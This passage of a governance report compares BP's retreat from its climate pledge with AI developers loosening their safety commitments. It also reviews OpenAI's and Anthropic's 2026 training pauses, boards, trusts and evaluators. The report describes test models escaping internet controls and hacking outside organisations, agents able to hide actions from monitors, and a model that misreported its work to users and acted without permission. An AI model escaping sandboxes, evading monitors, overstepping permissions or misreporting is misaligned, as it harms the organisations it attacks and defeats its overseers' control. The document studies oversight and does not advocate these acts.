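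Politics can explain only the later stage of BP's retreat. *'Too far, too fast'* (Blum, 2025) lists fading American support for clean-energy subsidies among BP's troubles, but BP first cut its pledge just after the United States had introduced generous ones. The departure of Looney, the pledge's champion, cannot explain that first cut either, because he made it himself seven months before he resigned in September 2023.

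Auchincloss told Blum that BP had gone "too far too fast", and another executive, Gordon Birrell, said that with hindsight it had not invested enough in oil and gas. BP had learned something about profit, since margins in wind and solar had weakened and drivers had switched to electric cars more slowly than it expected. Looney had come closer to questioning the goal itself in 2023, when he said the world needed energy that was secure and affordable as well as lower in carbon. But none of them claimed that burning oil does less damage than BP had believed in 2020.

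BP kept a different promise from the same period. By 2025 it had cut emissions from its own operations by about 38% since 2019, beating its target of 20%. That target did not directly limit how much oil it could sell.

BP also failed to remove two rules that it could not change alone. In 2015 and 2019, shareholders had passed special resolutions that required the company to publish certain climate information. The board asked them to revoke both in April 2026, but got 47% of the vote when it needed 75%, Capital Brief reported. Manifest's *BP's AGM votes* (2026) warns against treating the result as only a climate protest, because shareholders were also angry at being shut out of decisions. The vote does show that BP's management could not drop a rule merely because it wanted to. It does not show that the output pledge would have survived under the same protection, because publishing information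 costs far less than leaving oil in the ground.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI developers write their own safety promises, get credit when they announce them, and can change them without anyone's permission. When they describe a revision, they often leave out what it weakened.

In the climate study, targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to publish environmental information, which complicates the case for stricter disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms there may face more pressure to hit their targets, which makes dropping one less damaging than missing it. AI developers may respond to closer scrutiny in the same way, by rewriting a rule before anyone can catch them breaking it. But targets disappeared less often at firms whose emissions the media followed closely, so more attention does not necessarily have this effect.

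Leading AI companies get far more of that attention than most firms with climate targets, and critics have spotted some of their changes within a day or so. The companies also depend on researchers who are hard to replace and can easily join a competitor. For both reasons, an AI developer should have more to lose by reneging than an airline does. That may still not be enough to prevent it, since Google went ahead with classified military work in 2026 despite bad publicity and resignations.

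In other respects an AI promise is easier to get out of. Anyone could compare BP's output with its goal of 1.5 million barrels a day, but deciding whether a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon takes expert judgement and often confidential test results. The pressure can also build much faster than it did for BP, which took four and a half years to abandon its ten-year goal. An AI developer can lose its lead over a rival in the time it takes to finish a safety test.

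A broken AI safety commitment could also do more damage than a broken climate pledge. The 1,041 firms in the climate study together produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions, or roughly 0.005% each on average, so one firm's broken promise adds very little to the total, and others can make up for it with deeper cuts. But a single AI model might enable a catastrophe, and if its developer skimps on security and someone steals the weights, no other company can make up for that by being more careful.

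## Pausing by choice after the 2026 incidents

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work on their most advanced models several times, even though both had spent the previous two years loosening rules that could have forced them to do so. The companies lost time and money as a result, but only one of the pauses clearly followed from a written promise.

### Required and chosen restraint

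A pause is required if a published rule says when it must begin and what the company must do before ending it, and chosen if the company decides both itself.

Suppose a developer stops a training run to repair its monitoring and expects the work to take four weeks. In the second week a rival releases a better model, and the developer restarts the run with the repairs half finished. If a rule required the pause, the developer has broken the rule or must amend it, and anyone who notices can point to the text. If the pause was voluntary, the developer has broken no rule and may not need to tell anyone. It risks its reputation only if it has announced how long the pause will last, because the announcement is a small promise.

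In practice, voluntary and required pauses overlap because companies interpret their own rules. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its Preparedness Framework, with oversight from a board committee, so even a required pause ends when they judge the safeguards good enough. The rule still helps because they have to justify that judgement against a written standard.

### The July incident

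In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Other developers had incidents like OpenAI's. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google later admitted to similar break-ins by their models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

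### What OpenAI stopped in August

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each piece of work separately before letting that work resume.

On 7 August OpenAI also paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. This pause has the clearest basis in the framework, whose rule on Critical models applies during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required. Strictly, the rule applies only once a model reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI applied it more than three weeks before confirming that rating.

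The largest pause is harder to classify. On 18 August OpenAI revealed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI was also still holding back its largest planned training run. It gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons, and said it had used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

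OpenAI did not say how much of this pause concerned Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the framework required. The framework's duties depend on what a model can do, and a break-in during testing does not trigger them. A company that stopped only when its rules required it to might have kept training its other models throughout August.

That is a real argument for leaving room for judgement, since people write rules before they know what will go wrong. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

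OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. This figure is an estimate and applies only to the work being monitored, so The Next Web overstated it by calling it "a fifth of the machine" and the only number to which anyone could hold OpenAI. If the monitored work took 30% of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would need an extra 6% of the total. That is still a lot of computing power to use on something that customers never see.

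### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the live internet.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. No published rule set how secure the systems had to be before training resumed. OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent might still find a harder one.

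OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so the public had no chance to object beforehand. A day earlier, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems after a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Outsiders therefore had mostly OpenAI's word that the flaws were fixed.

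### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had just paused.

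The framework has no release threshold for dishonesty or for exceeding permission. It might still have led OpenAI to the same decision, because it requires strong safeguards for a model with Critical cyber capability, and a model that ignores the limits of its task could undermine those safeguards. But OpenAI publicly attributed the decision to the test results, and Sam Altman told CNBC that it was in the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users.

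If he is right, the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. A company has commercial reasons to withhold a model that misleads its customers, so this case does not show how OpenAI would treat a dangerous model that customers liked. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, still gave OpenAI "kudos" for cancelling the release and being open about it, and found its reasons compelling. He also argued that the company could easily skip a version, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month before.

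OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so the cancellation set the company back by weeks.

### What became of the new framework

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together and suit more capable models. It also planned to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI did not consider the new measures simply a reaction to the breach. Axios and The Next Web wrote that most of the framework dated from 2023, although OpenAI had replaced its release rule and many of its thresholds in April 2025.

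As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes its current process. A model now goes through up to three stages: research in sealed environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. It must pass a safety review before advancing to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

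Several of the emergency measures have survived in this process.

| Emergency measure | What OpenAI described in November |
|---|---|
| Keep risky research work off the internet | It trains frontier models without live internet access |
| Monitor all training and tests that involve tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more | It monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments with tools |
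| Require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training | It still requires this, and has added safety cases |
| Have AI agents attack its own research systems | Teams of its strongest models do this continuously |
| Pause training | It may pause again when it needs more time to meet its standards |

By then OpenAI had kept these measures in place for months and expanded some of them, so they were more than a gesture made while the scandal was in the news. It is less clear that OpenAI has committed to keeping them. It called training without internet access "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, which leaves it free to change course when it thinks those have improved. It also wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, which does not guarantee a review.

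One small measure from August comes closer to a binding rule because it specifies a trigger, an action, a deadline and who is responsible. When OpenAI's monitors raise their most severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, after admitting that one of its teams had noticed some of the agents' misbehaviour in late May. OpenAI could still change any of these rules whenever it liked.

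At the end of 2026, OpenAI's practice was therefore stricter in several ways than its published framework, the reverse of ordinary decoupling, in which written policy is stricter than practice. People are safer while that lasts, but OpenAI could later relax a measure it had described only in a blog post without amending the framework, and someone comparing versions of the framework would not see the change.

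### Anthropic's summer pause

After its own disclosures in July, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its in-house tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also halted some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

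Anthropic announced these pauses about a month after it disclosed the incidents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required a delay only in certain situations that depended on its rivals, and security failures during testing were not among them. Anthropic appears to have paused by choice, and it could have ended the pauses whenever it wanted.

### Six weeks without an incident

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing AI development that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

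Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. It was setting up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

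It also planned to experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new model that advanced the frontier for research on making future models more capable. During that period, it could still use the model for safety and security research once it had cleared the model for internal use.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because the gap between American developers is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and about 12–23% of a lead of six to twelve months. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, stopping all progress for six weeks would lose as much improvement as a twelve-week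 stop the year before. The actual loss should be smaller, because Anthropic postponed the pre-training of one model rather than stopping all its research.

The delay came twenty days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. That finding committed Anthropic to plans for security and alignment, but not to a pause. Some of the work Amodei described fits those plans, but he called Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral", and the news reports on his essay do not attribute the delay to the policy.

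The delay weakens part of Anthropic's case for rewriting the policy. In February, Anthropic had argued that a responsible developer could do harm by pausing while others continued. Nine months later, it delayed a model on its own, in a race Amodei considered close, because it judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. A long pause might still be too damaging to promise, but Anthropic could apparently have kept a promise to make short ones.

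Outsiders can check very little about the delay, since only people inside Anthropic know when it had planned to start training. A company that was waiting for chips or data could present a postponement as a safety measure, and the public could not tell the difference. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be better able to check.

### How much the pauses prove

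Taken at face value, these acts show that companies can act on safety concerns without a binding promise. Anthropic's pause commitment caused no publicly known pause in the 29 months it was in force, but the company delayed a major training run after dropping it. OpenAI disrupted its research twice in two months and accepted permanently higher running costs. Both companies responded to dangers they had not anticipated in their written policies. Someone judging them by their conduct could reasonably find them more careful in late 2026 than when their promises were stronger.

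However, the costs are weaker evidence than they appear that the companies acted on more than self-interest. All but two of these acts closely followed a security failure, when carrying on as normal would have invited worse publicity, lawsuits and perhaps new laws. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults that customers would have noticed. The pauses with a stated length lasted two weeks, eleven days and at least six weeks. A company that cared only about its own interests might accept delays this short, even if it would abandon a longer one once a rival caught up.

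Anthropic's delay is the best evidence for the more favourable view, because the company had no incident of its own to answer for. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI, even though it had been listed for only eleven days and its new shareholders might have been expected to object. One day's trading does not show that investors like delays, and the essay gave them many other things to react to, but the rise suggests that a short delay need not alarm them.

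Critics doubt that such restraint will last, because it depends on what a few leaders believe. Amodei wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had not explained why he believed this, or why anyone should expect him to notice if he was wrong and then stop. The same executives approved, or at least accepted, the changes that removed or weakened the earlier promises. If competition, investors or politics pushed them towards those changes, the same pressures could push them to end a pause, which would not require a policy change.

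There are already signs that restraint can lapse quickly. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which was then ahead, should respond by not releasing a new top model until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up or OpenAI released another upgrade. By mid-November both companies had released new top models.

The Next Web makes a similar point about an earlier episode in a sceptical timeline of Anthropic's year. It reports that the company withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model anyway. A company that holds a model back to finish its safeguards is supposed to release it eventually, so this sequence is less damning than it sounds. The release should be judged by whether the safeguards were ready, but a company that chose to wait has not promised to show anyone that they were.

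Amodei accepts much of this criticism. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants legislation to make such safeguards mandatory. He also hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time.

He has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January 2027. That decision could reveal more than the original announcement did, especially if a rival is about to overtake the company. But if Anthropic starts training on schedule, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it was ready unless it has published what it meant by "satisfied".

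## Protection inside the company: boards, trusts, staff and evaluators

Directors, trustees, employees and visiting evaluators may all have views on whether Anthropic should extend its delay in January 2027, but some of them can influence the decision much more than others.

Some people can only see what a company is planning. Others can object in a way that hurts the company, for instance by publishing a criticism. A few can block a decision because the company needs their consent. Suppose a developer wants to scrap its rule that every new model gets three months of testing. An evaluator who reads the draft policy can see the change coming, and she can object if her contract lets her write about it. If the change requires a director's vote, that director can block it.

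Internal protection also depends on which decisions a person or committee can block. A committee might be able to halt a release but have no say when the company rewrites its release rules. If the committee's power to halt a release depends on those rules, the company can remove that power by editing them.

### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. Under the current text, the board must approve these changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

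The board can therefore block a change, while the Trust can only object. The public may not see the new text until it is in force.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, decides what the policy means, and is one of the people who receive reports of violations. Someone who applies a rule every day is well placed to notice its faults, but is also under the most pressure to find faults when the rule threatens to delay a launch.

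The procedure faced its hardest test in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3 made that commitment depend on rivals, and the board's power to veto changes did not prevent it. The changelog entry describes version 3 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to Anthropic's announcement for the reasons. It does not record how the directors voted, what the Trust advised, or whether either altered the draft, so it is unclear how closely the directors reviewed the change.

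The board had given up a smaller check in October 2024, when Anthropic stopped asking it to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often. The reason is sensible, since directors who meet a few times a year cannot keep up with test design. But the change left management to choose the tests that determine whether a rule applies.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. It explained the change in its changelog but not on its policy page. The company argued that the weapons scenarios involve many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this, and that only a few employees could steal a model. The argument is open to dispute, because one employee who sold the weights could put the model in many hands. Still, Anthropic did explain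 the edit, which weakens the case for calling it re-decoupling.

Anthropic could strengthen the procedure by requiring the Trust's approval instead of its advice. But a veto would also protect bad rules, and several of the RSP's early rules needed fixing. A narrower version would require approval only for changes that the Trust thinks would loosen the RSP.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an attempt to fit the company's governance to the challenges of very powerful AI. The Trust's power comes from a special class of shares, which lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and later three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees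 also get advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company.

The Trust cannot dismiss managers itself. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the company's 2026 prospectus. But the board chooses the chief executive, and the Trust can replace most of the board. If the trustees thought management was about to drop a vital rule, they could try to persuade the directors they had elected to vote against the change, or replace them with others who would. This power to block is real, but using it is slow and very disruptive, so the trustees would probably save it for an emergency. The directors they elect also have to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's public purpose,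 so they may reasonably disagree with the trustees.

Version 3.2 of the RSP, from April 2026, gave the Trust three further powers.

| The Trust's power | Kind | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings on training, tests, safeguards and risks (April 2026) | See | Anthropic prepares the briefings |
| Request an outside review of a Risk Report (April 2026) | Object | The review may stay private and cannot stop a release |
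| Approve the choice of outside reviewers (April 2026) | Block | Covers only who does the review |
| Advise on changes to the RSP | Object | The board decides |
| Approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Block | Applies only to that argument |
| Elect and remove a majority of directors | Block, indirectly | Slow, and the directors use their own judgement |

The April powers give the Trust more information and let it call in an expert when it doubts what management has told it. They came two months after version 3, so they could not have affected that decision, and they would not let the Trust stop a similar one.

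The Trust's only direct veto over a decision to go ahead with risky work is its power to approve Risk Reports. Williams and Freund wrote that the veto applies when such a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk, but version 3.4 requires approval only when the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role". The policy does not specify who judges this, but the Responsible Scaling Officer generally settles questions of interpretation. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model much more capable than those it has already assessed, but the policy does not explicitly require the Trust to approve that analysis. A model could therefore be in public use for months before the veto applied.

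The trustees' expertise also matters. In July 2026 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee. The four have experience in economics, global health, national security and law. Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looked like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. An economist can ask why a company wants to drop a promise, but it is harder to judge without technical training whether a test shows that a model cannot help build a weapon. The trustees may need the outside reviewers for that.

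### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It arranged its shares so that new shareholders could not easily push it to loosen costly rules, as BP's shareholders had pushed BP to do.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock. Ordinary investors get one vote per share, but a company formed by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders decide by majority how to vote that share. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders on those matters. The Trust still elects most of the board.

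The filing warned investors that this structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise is easier to believe because he and the other founders control the company's votes. But the founders could still change their minds, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it had any public shareholders.

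The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust. Before the listing, an online post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that stockholders could override or abolish it. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the charter then in force and was more reassuring. It found that the Trust's shares would exist until the Trust itself chose to convert them, and that Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers in the meantime. The listing brought a new charter. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, with employees voting through a class of stock that carries votes only on limited matters.

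If he is right, the Trust can resist outside investors, or managers who have lost the support of their staff, but not founders and employees who agree with each other. That may be a reasonable precaution against trustees who behave foolishly, but it also means the Trust is weakest when loosening a safety commitment is popular inside the company.

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominations and governance committee to be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

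### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

OpenAI once had a much stronger safeguard. The directors of a nonprofit controlled the business and owed its investors no duty to make a profit. In November 2023 they fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who owned valuable equity, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), which would have left the directors in control of a company with few employees.

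Fortune compares the arrangement with that of Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought the company. When Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor, called the structure "ill-considered", because the board could do its owner unlimited damage and was hard to remove. Directors whom the owner cannot easily remove are an advantage to anyone who wants a promise to bind. But Fried's complaint also suggests why such structures rarely last. Owners who lose money because of the board's decisions have the means and patience to oppose it, and if they cannot win a vote, they will try to replace the structure.

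OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025. The cap dated from 2019 and limited the earliest investors to 100 times their money, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI had also proposed a new company that the nonprofit would no longer control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. In the final restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and kept the right to appoint and remove its directors.

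OpenAI's profit cap limited how much investors could gain from OpenAI building very powerful AI first. Without it, a delay costs them more if OpenAI succeeds far beyond expectations. The cap was part of OpenAI's legal structure, which is harder to change than a policy on a website, and it lasted about six years.

In return for not opposing the deal, the attorneys general obtained undertakings. California's, Rob Bonta, set out his in a memorandum of understanding with the company. Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, listed these among hers:

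- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of its shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays a committee of the nonprofit, and can order measures up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings.
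- OpenAI must give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second undertaking is unusually strong because the committee's authority to stop a model does not come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The committee would keep that authority even if OpenAI raised every threshold in the framework. No body at Anthropic has equally direct power over releases.

The committee's record is less impressive than its powers. It could already delay releases when OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, yet the new version made outside audits optional and no longer covered persuasion. The members may have thought the new version was better, and in some respects it was. In 2026 OpenAI paused training several times and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does not appear to have said that the committee ordered any of this. A committee that never uses its veto may still be effective,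 because managers may hold back anything they expect it to refuse. However, outsiders cannot distinguish this from a committee that agrees with whatever managers propose.

Its independence is also limited. Most directors of the nonprofit also sat on the corporation's board when the restructuring took effect, and the Delaware undertakings required only two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the corporation's board within a year. Directors who have approved a business plan may be reluctant to halt a product that the plan depends on.

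### What staff can do

Employees see more than any director does and can often tell when a company is about to weaken a rule. Anthropic has tried to make it safer for them to speak up through a policy that lets them report possible violations anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. They can take a report about the officer to a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary and must be told promptly about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated procedure that also lets staff ask informally whether something would break the rules.

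These channels help against breaches but are much less useful against re-decoupling, because an employee cannot report the company for violating a rule it has removed. Before February 2026, someone who learned that Anthropic was training a model without the required safeguards could have reported a violation of the pause commitment. Under version 3, the same conduct may not be a violation. The yearly outside review of compliance has the same gap, because it checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether they were good enough.

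Staff can instead raise concerns in public, but exit agreements can prevent this. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns, and says that any non-disparagement clause it does offer will allow them to disclose that the clause exists. Disclosure matters because keeping these clauses secret also hides how many people have signed them.

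The dispute over OpenAI's old exit agreements is one of the clearest cases of staff changing a company's behavior. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose his shares. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement clause and said it would not take back their equity. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking developers to give up such agreements and set up anonymous channels to their boards. Anthropic added a limit on non-disparagement to its RSP that October, though the letter may not have been the reason.

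Staff have also won larger disputes. Google's employees got the company to drop Project Maven and publish its weapons pledge in 2018, and OpenAI's employees got their chief executive reinstated. But the 2024 letter at DeepMind and the 2026 letters about classified military work failed, as did the resignations that followed.

The number of staff involved explains part of the difference. Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Only a small minority of DeepMind's staff signed the letter there, which made no threat. The companies also had different amounts to lose by giving in. OpenAI lost almost nothing by releasing former staff from a gag, and Maven was a small contract for Google, but by 2026 military work was part of Google's strategy.

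The OpenAI revolt gives reason to doubt that staff will protect safety promises. In the most effective act of collective pressure by employees in the industry's history, they defeated the board that was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. Many no doubt believed that the board had acted badly. But they also owned shares, and employees whose savings depend on the next launch have a reason to dislike a rule that delays it. Now that Anthropic is listed, its staff can also see the value of their shares every day.

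### Reviewers who read the Risk Reports

In its policy, Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports, and calls the practice an experiment. The company picks the reviewers with the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation cannot hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. A reviewer also should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income and reputation.

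Anthropic can withhold material from these reviewers only when the law requires it or when it must do so to protect its legal rights, so it cannot withhold a passage merely because it is sensitive. It may, however, divide a report among several reviewers, in which case no single reviewer needs to see all of it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their disagreements and to say whether its redactions are justified, and they may also criticise how it conducted the review.

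The reviewers cannot block anything, and they comment late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the models before the report goes to the board and the Trust. The reviewers receive it up to a week after that and have 30 days to respond, so the public may wait 37 days after the board receives the report to learn that an expert thinks it is wrong. Anthropic says it will try to move this review ahead of the board's, which would be a large improvement because directors could read the criticism while there was still something to decide.

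A full review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The company's November 2026 finding on automated research does not clearly meet that second condition, because Anthropic based the finding on models it expected to build. If no model in the February 2027 report has crossed the threshold, Anthropic would not need a full review under a strict reading of the rule. It would still need an outside review of its progress on the security and alignment plans that the finding triggered.

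METR can object to Anthropic's risk judgments but cannot veto them. In August, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said publicly that the company might already have crossed the research threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met less than three months later. METR may have had some influence on that decision, though Anthropic gave its own reasons. Anthropic also redacted METR's October assessment, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Reviewers in that position can tell the public that they disagree but cannot show why, so readers have to decide whom to trust.

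### Evaluators who work inside

An embedded evaluator works within a developer for an extended period instead of waiting for a finished report. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz inferred from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would admit evaluators on its own, but would follow the rest of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did.

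Someone inside the company can check things that no report would mention, such as whether managers turned down the safety team's requests for chips. The superalignment pledge might have gone differently if an outsider had been able to publish how much computing power the team requested and received each quarter.

OpenAI's experience in October 2026 shows the limits of outside evaluation. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the public could not have learned about in any other way. The two groups could examine the systems and object, but OpenAI decided when to resume training, and it had already done so when they published their findings.

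An evaluator with a veto would in effect share responsibility for running the company without answering to its owners, which is Fried's complaint about the ice cream board. A developer might also respond by showing her less. A right to delay would be a more modest power. If evaluators could hold up a training run or a policy change for two weeks while they published their reasons, the company would still make the final decision, but only after the criticism had appeared. Both companies have chosen pauses of about that length or longer, so the delay would be manageable.

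Version 3.4 of the RSP gives embedded evaluators no role because it predates Amodei's commitment by two months. Until Anthropic writes them into the policy, it could remove them without having to amend the policy or ask the board or the Trust.

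## Protection from outside: law, audits and contracts

A company can drop its own policy or dismiss the evaluators it invited whenever it wants, but it cannot cancel a law or a signed contract by itself. In the inequality that compares the losses from delay with the losses from reneging, outside enforcement raises the legal penalty for reneging, which is close to zero for most voluntary promises.

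How much a law protects safety commitments depends on what it penalizes. It can punish a company for breaking its published rule, for changing the rule without telling anyone, or for having too weak a rule. American AI laws have concentrated on breaches and undisclosed changes, so a company that openly loosens its safety framework and then follows the looser version has usually done nothing illegal.

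### California's SB 53

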